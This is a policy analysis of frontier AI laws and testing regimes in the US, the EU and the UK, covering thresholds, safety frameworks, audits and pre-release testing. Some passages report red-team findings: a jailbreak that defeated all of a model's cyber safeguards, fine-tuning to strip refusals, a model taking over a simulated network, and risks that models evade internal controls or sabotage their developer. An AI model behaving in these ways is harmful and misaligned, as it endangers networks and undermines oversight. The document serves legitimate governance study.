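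The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so the official could correct only thresholds that are too low. The official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", even though those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If small models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

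### Gains that barely change the total

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. California and the EU both count the compute it uses, but a small amount can add a lot of capability. DeepSeek applied it to the base version of V3 and reported that the model's score on a demanding school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The company later said this took about 4% as many chip-hours as training V3. Adding 4% to V3's total compute leaves it far below the 10^25 threshold. Some developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, which will push more of their models over the thresholds.

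Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs so that it picks up some of the large model's abilities, is harder to deal with. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates 1 trillion tokens of training text for a 30-billion-parameter model, which is trained on 20 trillion tokens in all. Training the small model takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text adds 0.8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The Commission would count both, for a total of 4.4 × 10^24, but would leave out the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model. The small model therefore stays under the threshold, even though its abilities partly depend on that earlier training.

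New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state dropped this rule when it aligned its law with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Developers now have more consistent rules, but the amended law no longer covers capable models distilled at low cost.

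Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after release to work on a problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when testers allowed it about 172 times as much compute. The model's training was the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at training would have missed the difference.

### What a revenue test adds

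A revenue test spares universities and small companies the heavier duties, and a regulator can check revenue more easily than compute. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up could spend $3 billion of its investors' money training a model above 10^26 operations and sell nothing. In California it would be a frontier developer, so it would have to report serious incidents but not write a safety framework. It would also escape the heavier duties under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires revenue above $50 million in addition to its spending test.

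California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Models the public never uses

The EU's duties depend on whether a model is placed on the market. The Commission interprets this to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model used in a bank's customer service could therefore be covered even if customers never interact with it. It is much less clear whether the duties apply when an AI company uses its best model only to do research and write code for the next one, and no EU court has settled the question. The company could argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. A regulator could reply that this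 work is essential to the company's public products.

California avoids this problem because it covers developers from the start of training. A large developer's safety framework must address the risks of using its models internally, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. Illinois has a similar duty, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). This is the clearest coverage of internal models in any law now in force. It is still fairly limited, because developers write the summaries themselves and, in California, can propose their own reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

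The other two regimes largely do not cover internal models. Executive Order 14409 schedules voluntary access for officials around a model's planned release, so a model that a company intends to keep internal has no obvious date for review. China's Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore keep a model internal that is far more capable than anything on sale and have no obligations to the CAC under these measures.

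Other people can modify open-weight models after release. In the EU, a modifier generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the modifier can't find out how much compute went into a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. California's definition also seems to leave out most modifiers, since it depends on how much compute the developer itself used.

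This threshold makes sense because a lower one would cover thousands of small companies and hobbyists who pose no danger, and regulators couldn't supervise them all anyway. But it means that the original developer has to consider what others may do to a model before publishing it. The EU at least ends its exemptions for open-source models once a model has systemic risk, so these developers can't use them to avoid their obligations.

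### A threshold that nobody outside can see

Unlike a compute threshold, Executive Order 14409's test measures what a model can do, so it could cover a small distilled model that is good at hacking. Keeping the threshold secret prevents developers from training a model to score just below it. Publishing the tests may also reveal weaknesses in real networks or show foreign governments what the NSA can detect.

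But because the order's threshold is secret, a developer planning a training run can't work out whether the finished model will be covered. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two similar models alike, or whether it moved the threshold because a favoured company was about to cross it. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold.

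The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the tests are badly designed, nobody outside has both the access and the expertise to notice. The director must consult other officials, but they are all inside the government. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in models that are good at hacking.

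Letting one body both decide which models are covered and enforce the rules is not always a serious problem, but it is much more worrying when the standard is secret and nobody can appeal. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold, designate individual models and enforce the rules. But the threshold is public, the Commission must hear a developer and give reasons before rejecting its objections, and the EU's courts have the final word on what the Act means. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the US government.

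The Federation's remedy is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, and some already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They would probably catch technical mistakes, but they would be less useful against a mistaken decision that their sponsor wanted.

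## Requiring developers to disclose safety measures and submit to audits

California, New York and Illinois mostly require frontier developers to document how they plan to handle catastrophic risks and how they applied the plan to each new model. None of the three states sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

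### What a developer must write down

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a capability is dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, the security of unreleased model parameters, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's controls. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

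Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the time they release it. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic details, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can instead provide the same information in a system card.

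SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to the state.

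The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers almost the same subjects, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. New York's office can also write new rules, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks or publish more information. This power could matter more than the differences in current wording, because officials could respond to vague frameworks without waiting for the legislature. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, copies most of California's text. Its framework and audit requirements both start in January 2028.

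The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk, is more demanding. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety and security framework within five business days of confirming it. For each model, they also submit a report with test results and their reasons for judging the risks acceptable. They must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They commit to proceeding with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

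The Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center contrasts the compulsory outside assessment in the Great American AI Act draft with the EU's reliance on a manufacturer's own declaration. That contrast is much more accurate for the AI Act's rules on products than for its rules on frontier models, and the centre concedes that general-purpose AI does not fit a framework designed for products.

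| | California and New York | Illinois from 2028 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the full framework | Nobody outside the company, by default | The auditor | The AI Office |
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| Required outside check | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
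| Who sets the danger thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the AI Office can dispute them |

### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

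Signatories can point to the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, but Meta, which did not sign, must show this another way. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* cites American companies' signatures as evidence that many building blocks of a federal safety regime already exist. The signatures are fair evidence that companies can accept the Code's terms, but weaker evidence of what they would do if the AI Act did not back the Code.

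### When a developer moves its own threshold

The main weakness of these laws is that they hold a developer to a plan it wrote itself. Suppose a large developer's framework restricts any model that can break into at least 40% of a set of practice networks without human help. The company may not sell such a model until it has limited the model's cyber functions to vetted customers and tightened the security around its parameters. On 1 March a new model scores 48%, and the safeguards would take four months to build.

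1. On 3 March the company raises the threshold to 60%. Its written reason is that the practice networks have no human defenders, so the scores overstate the danger.
2. On 5 March it releases the model without the extra safeguards. The transparency report gives the score of 48% and concludes that the model is below the threshold.
3. On 2 April it publishes the amended framework and its reason. California allows 30 days for this, so the public learns of the new rule four weeks after the release.

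The company has followed its framework throughout. California's attorney general could argue that the stated reason was misleading, but a careful expert might well agree with that reason. The state would have a better case if the company had left the 40% rule on its website and let customers believe it still applied. The company would clearly have broken SB 53 if it had released the model without changing the rule first, so its compliance depends on having rewritten its plan before the release.

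In the EU, a signatory would have to send the AI Office the new framework within days and explain the change. The office could then dispute the plan itself by arguing that a 60% threshold doesn't meet the AI Act's requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks, though it might lose.

Companies change their frameworks close to a release. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model to exclude certain threats from insiders. The company published the change, and outside researchers criticised it. Disclosure let people see what had happened, as intended, but it did not change the decision.

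Vague wording in a safety framework can have the same effect as an amendment, because the company that wrote the framework is also the first to interpret it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

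Holding companies to their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A company can break the law in many more ways if its framework sets precise thresholds and firm deadlines than if it only promises to "consider appropriate mitigations." Companies can also put some promises in a separate, voluntary document. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it withdrew a pledge to pause development from that policy. The ban on misleading statements still covers claims in either document.

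Timing is a good argument for starting with disclosure. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that detailed rules could not keep up with frontier AI, so lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency. A legislature that set a threshold for models' hacking ability in 2024 would probably have chosen tests that current models pass easily, and it would have had to decide questions on which experts disagreed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that SB 53 largely codifies what major companies already claim to do, which makes competition between them fairer. A company can still save money by publishing a weak safety framework, though no longer by publishing nothing.

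### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Major developers published frameworks and system cards before any law required them. In the findings of SB 53, legislators acknowledged this but said that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Research from 2025 supports their conclusion.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model parameters from theft. The paper used only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting parameters was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept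 its promise. It does not prove that the company had poor security, as there are good reasons not to publish the details.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

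Some of those criteria may be too strict for such a young field, since nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way engineers estimate the failure rate of a valve. But the researchers calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not adopting practices that at least one competitor already followed.

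Voluntary disclosure can also shrink. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Some of the companies and indicators in the index also changed between the two editions, which may explain part of the drop.

All three studies use evidence from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they provide a baseline for judging the law but cannot show whether it worked. A simple before-and-after comparison would not show this either, because the EU's duties began five months earlier and most of the leading American developers had signed the Code. Researchers could learn more from disclosures that SB 53 requires but the Code does not, such as a public reason for every material change to a framework. If those disclosures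 became more common and more specific in 2026, some of the change could reasonably be attributed to SB 53.

### How the Illinois audit works

California and New York both considered compulsory audits but did not enact them. LegiPlex, a bill tracker, still summarises California's SB 53 as requiring annual independent audits, apparently based on an earlier draft. New York dropped its audit requirement from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore describes the Illinois law as a shift from transparency to verification.

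The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence from the state.

**Access.** The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for the auditor to defend its findings. The Act also gives the auditor no explicit right to test the model. An auditor who doubts a test score may be able to inspect the records behind it but not rerun the test.

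The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's framework and disclosure rules, and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. In the hacking example, the auditor would find that the company had followed its amended framework and published the change on time, but would not have to say whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

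Even so, a compliance audit could be quite valuable, because the rules it covers include the ban on misleading statements. The auditor can therefore compare the full test results with what the company told the public. If a worrying result were missing from a transparency report, the auditor could record that important omission.

An outside reviewer can also assess a company's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. The Illinois Act does not require this kind of review, but the FRONTIER Act would require it for the very largest developers.

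Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act lets the developer redact the report even when officials ask to see it, so a private firm chosen by the developer can see more than the officials who enforce the law. The attorney general might get the full report through an investigation, but would need grounds to open one, and the developer may have redacted the passage that would provide those grounds.

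### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 also calls for outside audits. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the monitoring and fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

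This audit is better than the one in Illinois in one respect, because an auditor who assesses whether controls work has to consider whether they would prevent harm. A company can follow its written procedures perfectly and still have controls that fail. But the accord is about a page long, and its four layers do not set a standard for "working", guarantee the auditor any particular access, or require the findings to be shared with the government or the public. A short visit could therefore satisfy the text, as could a thorough investigation.

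The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which would fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. Meta signed the accord after refusing the EU's much more detailed Code, which suggests that the accord demands less of companies.

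State law may give the accord a little legal force. If a company covered by SB 53 told the public that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, it would probably be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company could avoid this problem by not saying whether an auditor had approved its controls.

Shortly before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious promise. In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An annual auditor works mostly from records of past decisions, whereas an evaluator inside the company could learn of a decision while there is still time to object. In the hacking example, the evaluator might hear about the new threshold on 3 March, two days before the release.

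Whether the objection would matter depends on the evaluators' terms. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak, or whom the company can remove, is closer to a consultant than an overseer. Evaluators would also need access to models that the company uses only internally, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about them. These promises are voluntary, and a company under commercial pressure could narrow them just when outside scrutiny became inconvenient. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies by law.

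Close contact with a company can bias its auditors. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and have long worried that the examiners will adopt the bank's point of view. Rotating examiners helps, but each new one needs time to learn how the bank works. Learning this would be even harder at an AI company that changes its models every few months.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

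Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI bill failed earlier in 2026, said at the December debate in Washington that his colleagues were considering whether to make audits mandatory. Keith reported that they were also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor.

The conflict of interest is worse in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting because there are so few customers. Suppose a specialist firm audits four frontier developers for $3 million each. If one switches auditors over a harsh report, the firm loses a quarter of its income. The Illinois ban on tying the fee to the result doesn't remove this incentive, because a developer can still reward leniency with next year's contract. The Illinois Act also lacks two safeguards that Congress adopted after the Enron scandal, a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and a requirement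 that those auditors rotate their lead partners.

California has started with the quality of auditors, and Crowell & Moring reports that in October 2026 the state enacted laws creating a process for validating them. In 2025, one of the bills behind this effort, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The other, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct.

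The legal defence in the original SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from a lenient certifier. Registration and validation can keep out incompetent auditors and threaten dishonest ones with exclusion, but they do not stop a company from choosing the most lenient registered auditor.

A more direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government examine developers itself and accredit private verifiers. Developers could choose among the accredited verifiers for some of the work, but the government would eventually assign one verifier to each type of risk. It could also order an examination when it had cause for concern. The group's earlier paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier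 AI Governance*, argues that the government must keep the power to act when private assurance fails.

An experiment with polluting factories in India gives this proposal some support. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 plants in Gujarat. Factories there normally picked and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

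The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would be enough. Rechecking was also straightforward because a second inspector could put a probe in the same chimney. Nobody can use a similar measurement to recheck a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate, though a second team with access to the model could repeat tests of its hacking ability.

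Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, raised this difficulty at the December debate. He said that legislators first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Its existing AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, mainly covers whether an organisation has suitable processes. An auditor can check that fairly objectively, but a company could meet the standard and still release a dangerous model. Waiting for a complete standard would also delay the work that might lead to a good one. Illinois avoids the problem by auditing compliance first, but this leaves the harder question unaddressed.

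People also disagree about whether private firms should do this work. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, supports private verification of safety claims. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that a licensing agency would struggle to cover so many risks and would concentrate too much power over a technology that affects everything. In *Check Before Launch*, the centrist think tank Third Way is open to having models vetted by either CAISI or "independent verification organizations", the private auditors in the Obernolte and Trahan drafts. Private firms can hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government agency can. But a government with no experts of its own will struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one.

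Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), who would prefer a new expert agency, report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman and Musk praised the idea. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. Frontier AI has no federal regulator that could oversee an industry body in this way, so Congress would have to create one or give an existing agency the power.

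## Testing models before release in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Government testers run the model itself, while the audits in Illinois and the White House accord mostly examine a company's records and controls. In the United States and Britain, government testers can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but lawmakers designed that power mainly for models already on the market.

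### From the request for access to the report

CAISI and UK AISI do most of this testing, and a typical test at either goes roughly like this:

1. The developer tells the institute that a model is coming, or the institute asks for it. An earlier agreement usually covers confidentiality and security.
2. The testers get a late version of the model, normally running on the developer's own servers. The developer may go on training it or changing its filters during the test, so the public can end up with something slightly different.
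3. The developer decides which safeguards to switch off. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.
4. The testers set the model tasks, give it tools such as a command line, and run each task several times.
5. They report to the developer and often to other parts of government. The public learns whatever the two sides choose to publish.
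6. The developer fixes the problems, delays the release, or goes ahead anyway.

The third step determines what the test measures. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who had got past them, such as a thief with a stolen copy, while testing with them on shows how hard they are to get past. Testers need both versions because a model's capabilities don't show how well it is guarded.

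Testers need time because a model that can do a task may not succeed on every attempt. Suppose a model can take over a practice network in 5% of attempts. The chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.95^n, so testers who made ten attempts would miss the ability 60% of the time. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each attempt takes a day and testers can run two at a time, 59 attempts would take 30 days. In ten days they could make only 20 attempts and would have a 36% chance of missing the ability. They could run more attempts at once, but that would take more money and staff.

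Testers also have to read the steps a model took, and reading thousands of steps takes far longer than checking one answer. In AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, explains that when an AI agent books a flight, for example, older methods check only whether the booking is right and can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

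### CAISI's agreements and its new mission

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

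In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never been able to limit anyone, because its guidance was voluntary and it tested models by agreement. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign systems for hidden vulnerabilities, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. CAISI therefore tests American companies' products while helping to defend those companies against foreign regulators, which is an awkward combination even if the testers are scrupulous.

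CAISI continued testing under its new name. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. Fortune (2026) observed that an administration that had criticised Biden's oversight of AI was now considering broadly similar policies.

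CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Mitchell, in *SCOOP*, reports instead that Burns was still being hired when the department picked someone else. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, got the job but resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

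The White House has meanwhile taken more control of CAISI. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help run it. Reuters reported this in October, citing The Information's story about the plan to move three of the centre's staff. In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more money to the centre, which gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

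### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The executive order of June 2026 creates a second testing system alongside CAISI's agreements. Section 3 gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

The first of the section's three parts creates the classified tests of hacking ability that determine which models count as "covered". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

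The second part is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. They might be banks or power companies that want to fix their networks before the public gets the model.

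Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. If partners get a model on 1 October and the public gets it on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework as the order describes it.

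The third part says that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the section to block a release. But the clause doesn't take away powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

### What changed from the May draft

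Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, says Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The final order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted, whereas the draft went directly to the NIST director. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the two versions "practically the same document" and thought Sacks had won only a delay.

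That may be right about the politics, but the shorter window could affect the tests. At two attempts a day, as in the example above, 90 days would let testers reliably detect an ability that the model shows in about 1.7% of attempts. With only 30 days, the model would have to show the ability in about 5% of attempts for testers to detect it as reliably. Either rate would be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

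### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and invited companies to discuss it on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) says in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests assess what models can do in a cyberattack. The White House would not disclose the terms, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

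In September the White House framework for testing AI models was still confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. But Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House to publish the framework, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

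The reasons for keeping the order's threshold secret also apply to test questions and attack methods, but they don't explain why the public can't know how long reviews last, which companies take part or what happens after a bad result.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. Both Democrats and Republicans objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

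Despite the pause, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July. But in August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

### What UK AISI found

UK AISI has published more about frontier models' hacking abilities. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. In the main test, the model had to take full control of a simulated company network by completing a chain of 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

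Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a success rate between about 7% and 65%. The practice network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. The result was still worrying because many real organisations are not well defended.

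The score also depends on how much computation testers allow. A month earlier, the institute's researchers had reported that models made up to 59% more progress on such networks when they could use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million. A test with a low token limit can therefore make a model look safer than it would be if an attacker let it run for longer.

The institute tests safeguards too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, also from April, reports that UK AISI's experts spent six hours finding a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it sent back prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. Voluntary testing let OpenAI learn of a serious weakness and act on it before release, but did not stop it from releasing the model without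 an outside check of the fix.

The joint assessment in July covered Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna's letter quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The assessment was preliminary, and this finding does not show that any attempt succeeded. Testers can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but usually only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it.

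### The White House asks to go first

The companies that give UK AISI access to their models are mostly American, and the US government can interfere with that access. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Mint. A senior official said the administration wanted time to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

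Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The American argument has some merit, because a model that finds weaknesses in widely used software is dangerous to share, and every extra organisation with access is another place where it could leak. But delay also has a drawback for the United States. UK AISI has more money and has published more of its methods than CAISI, so its testers may catch something that American testers miss, and they have less time to do so if they get the model only after the American review.

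A British testing law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because such a law would most naturally apply to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic wasn't offering this one there. It would help more in the ordinary case, where a company wants British customers but would rather skip the test.

### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission can compel a developer to let it examine a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has demanded are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

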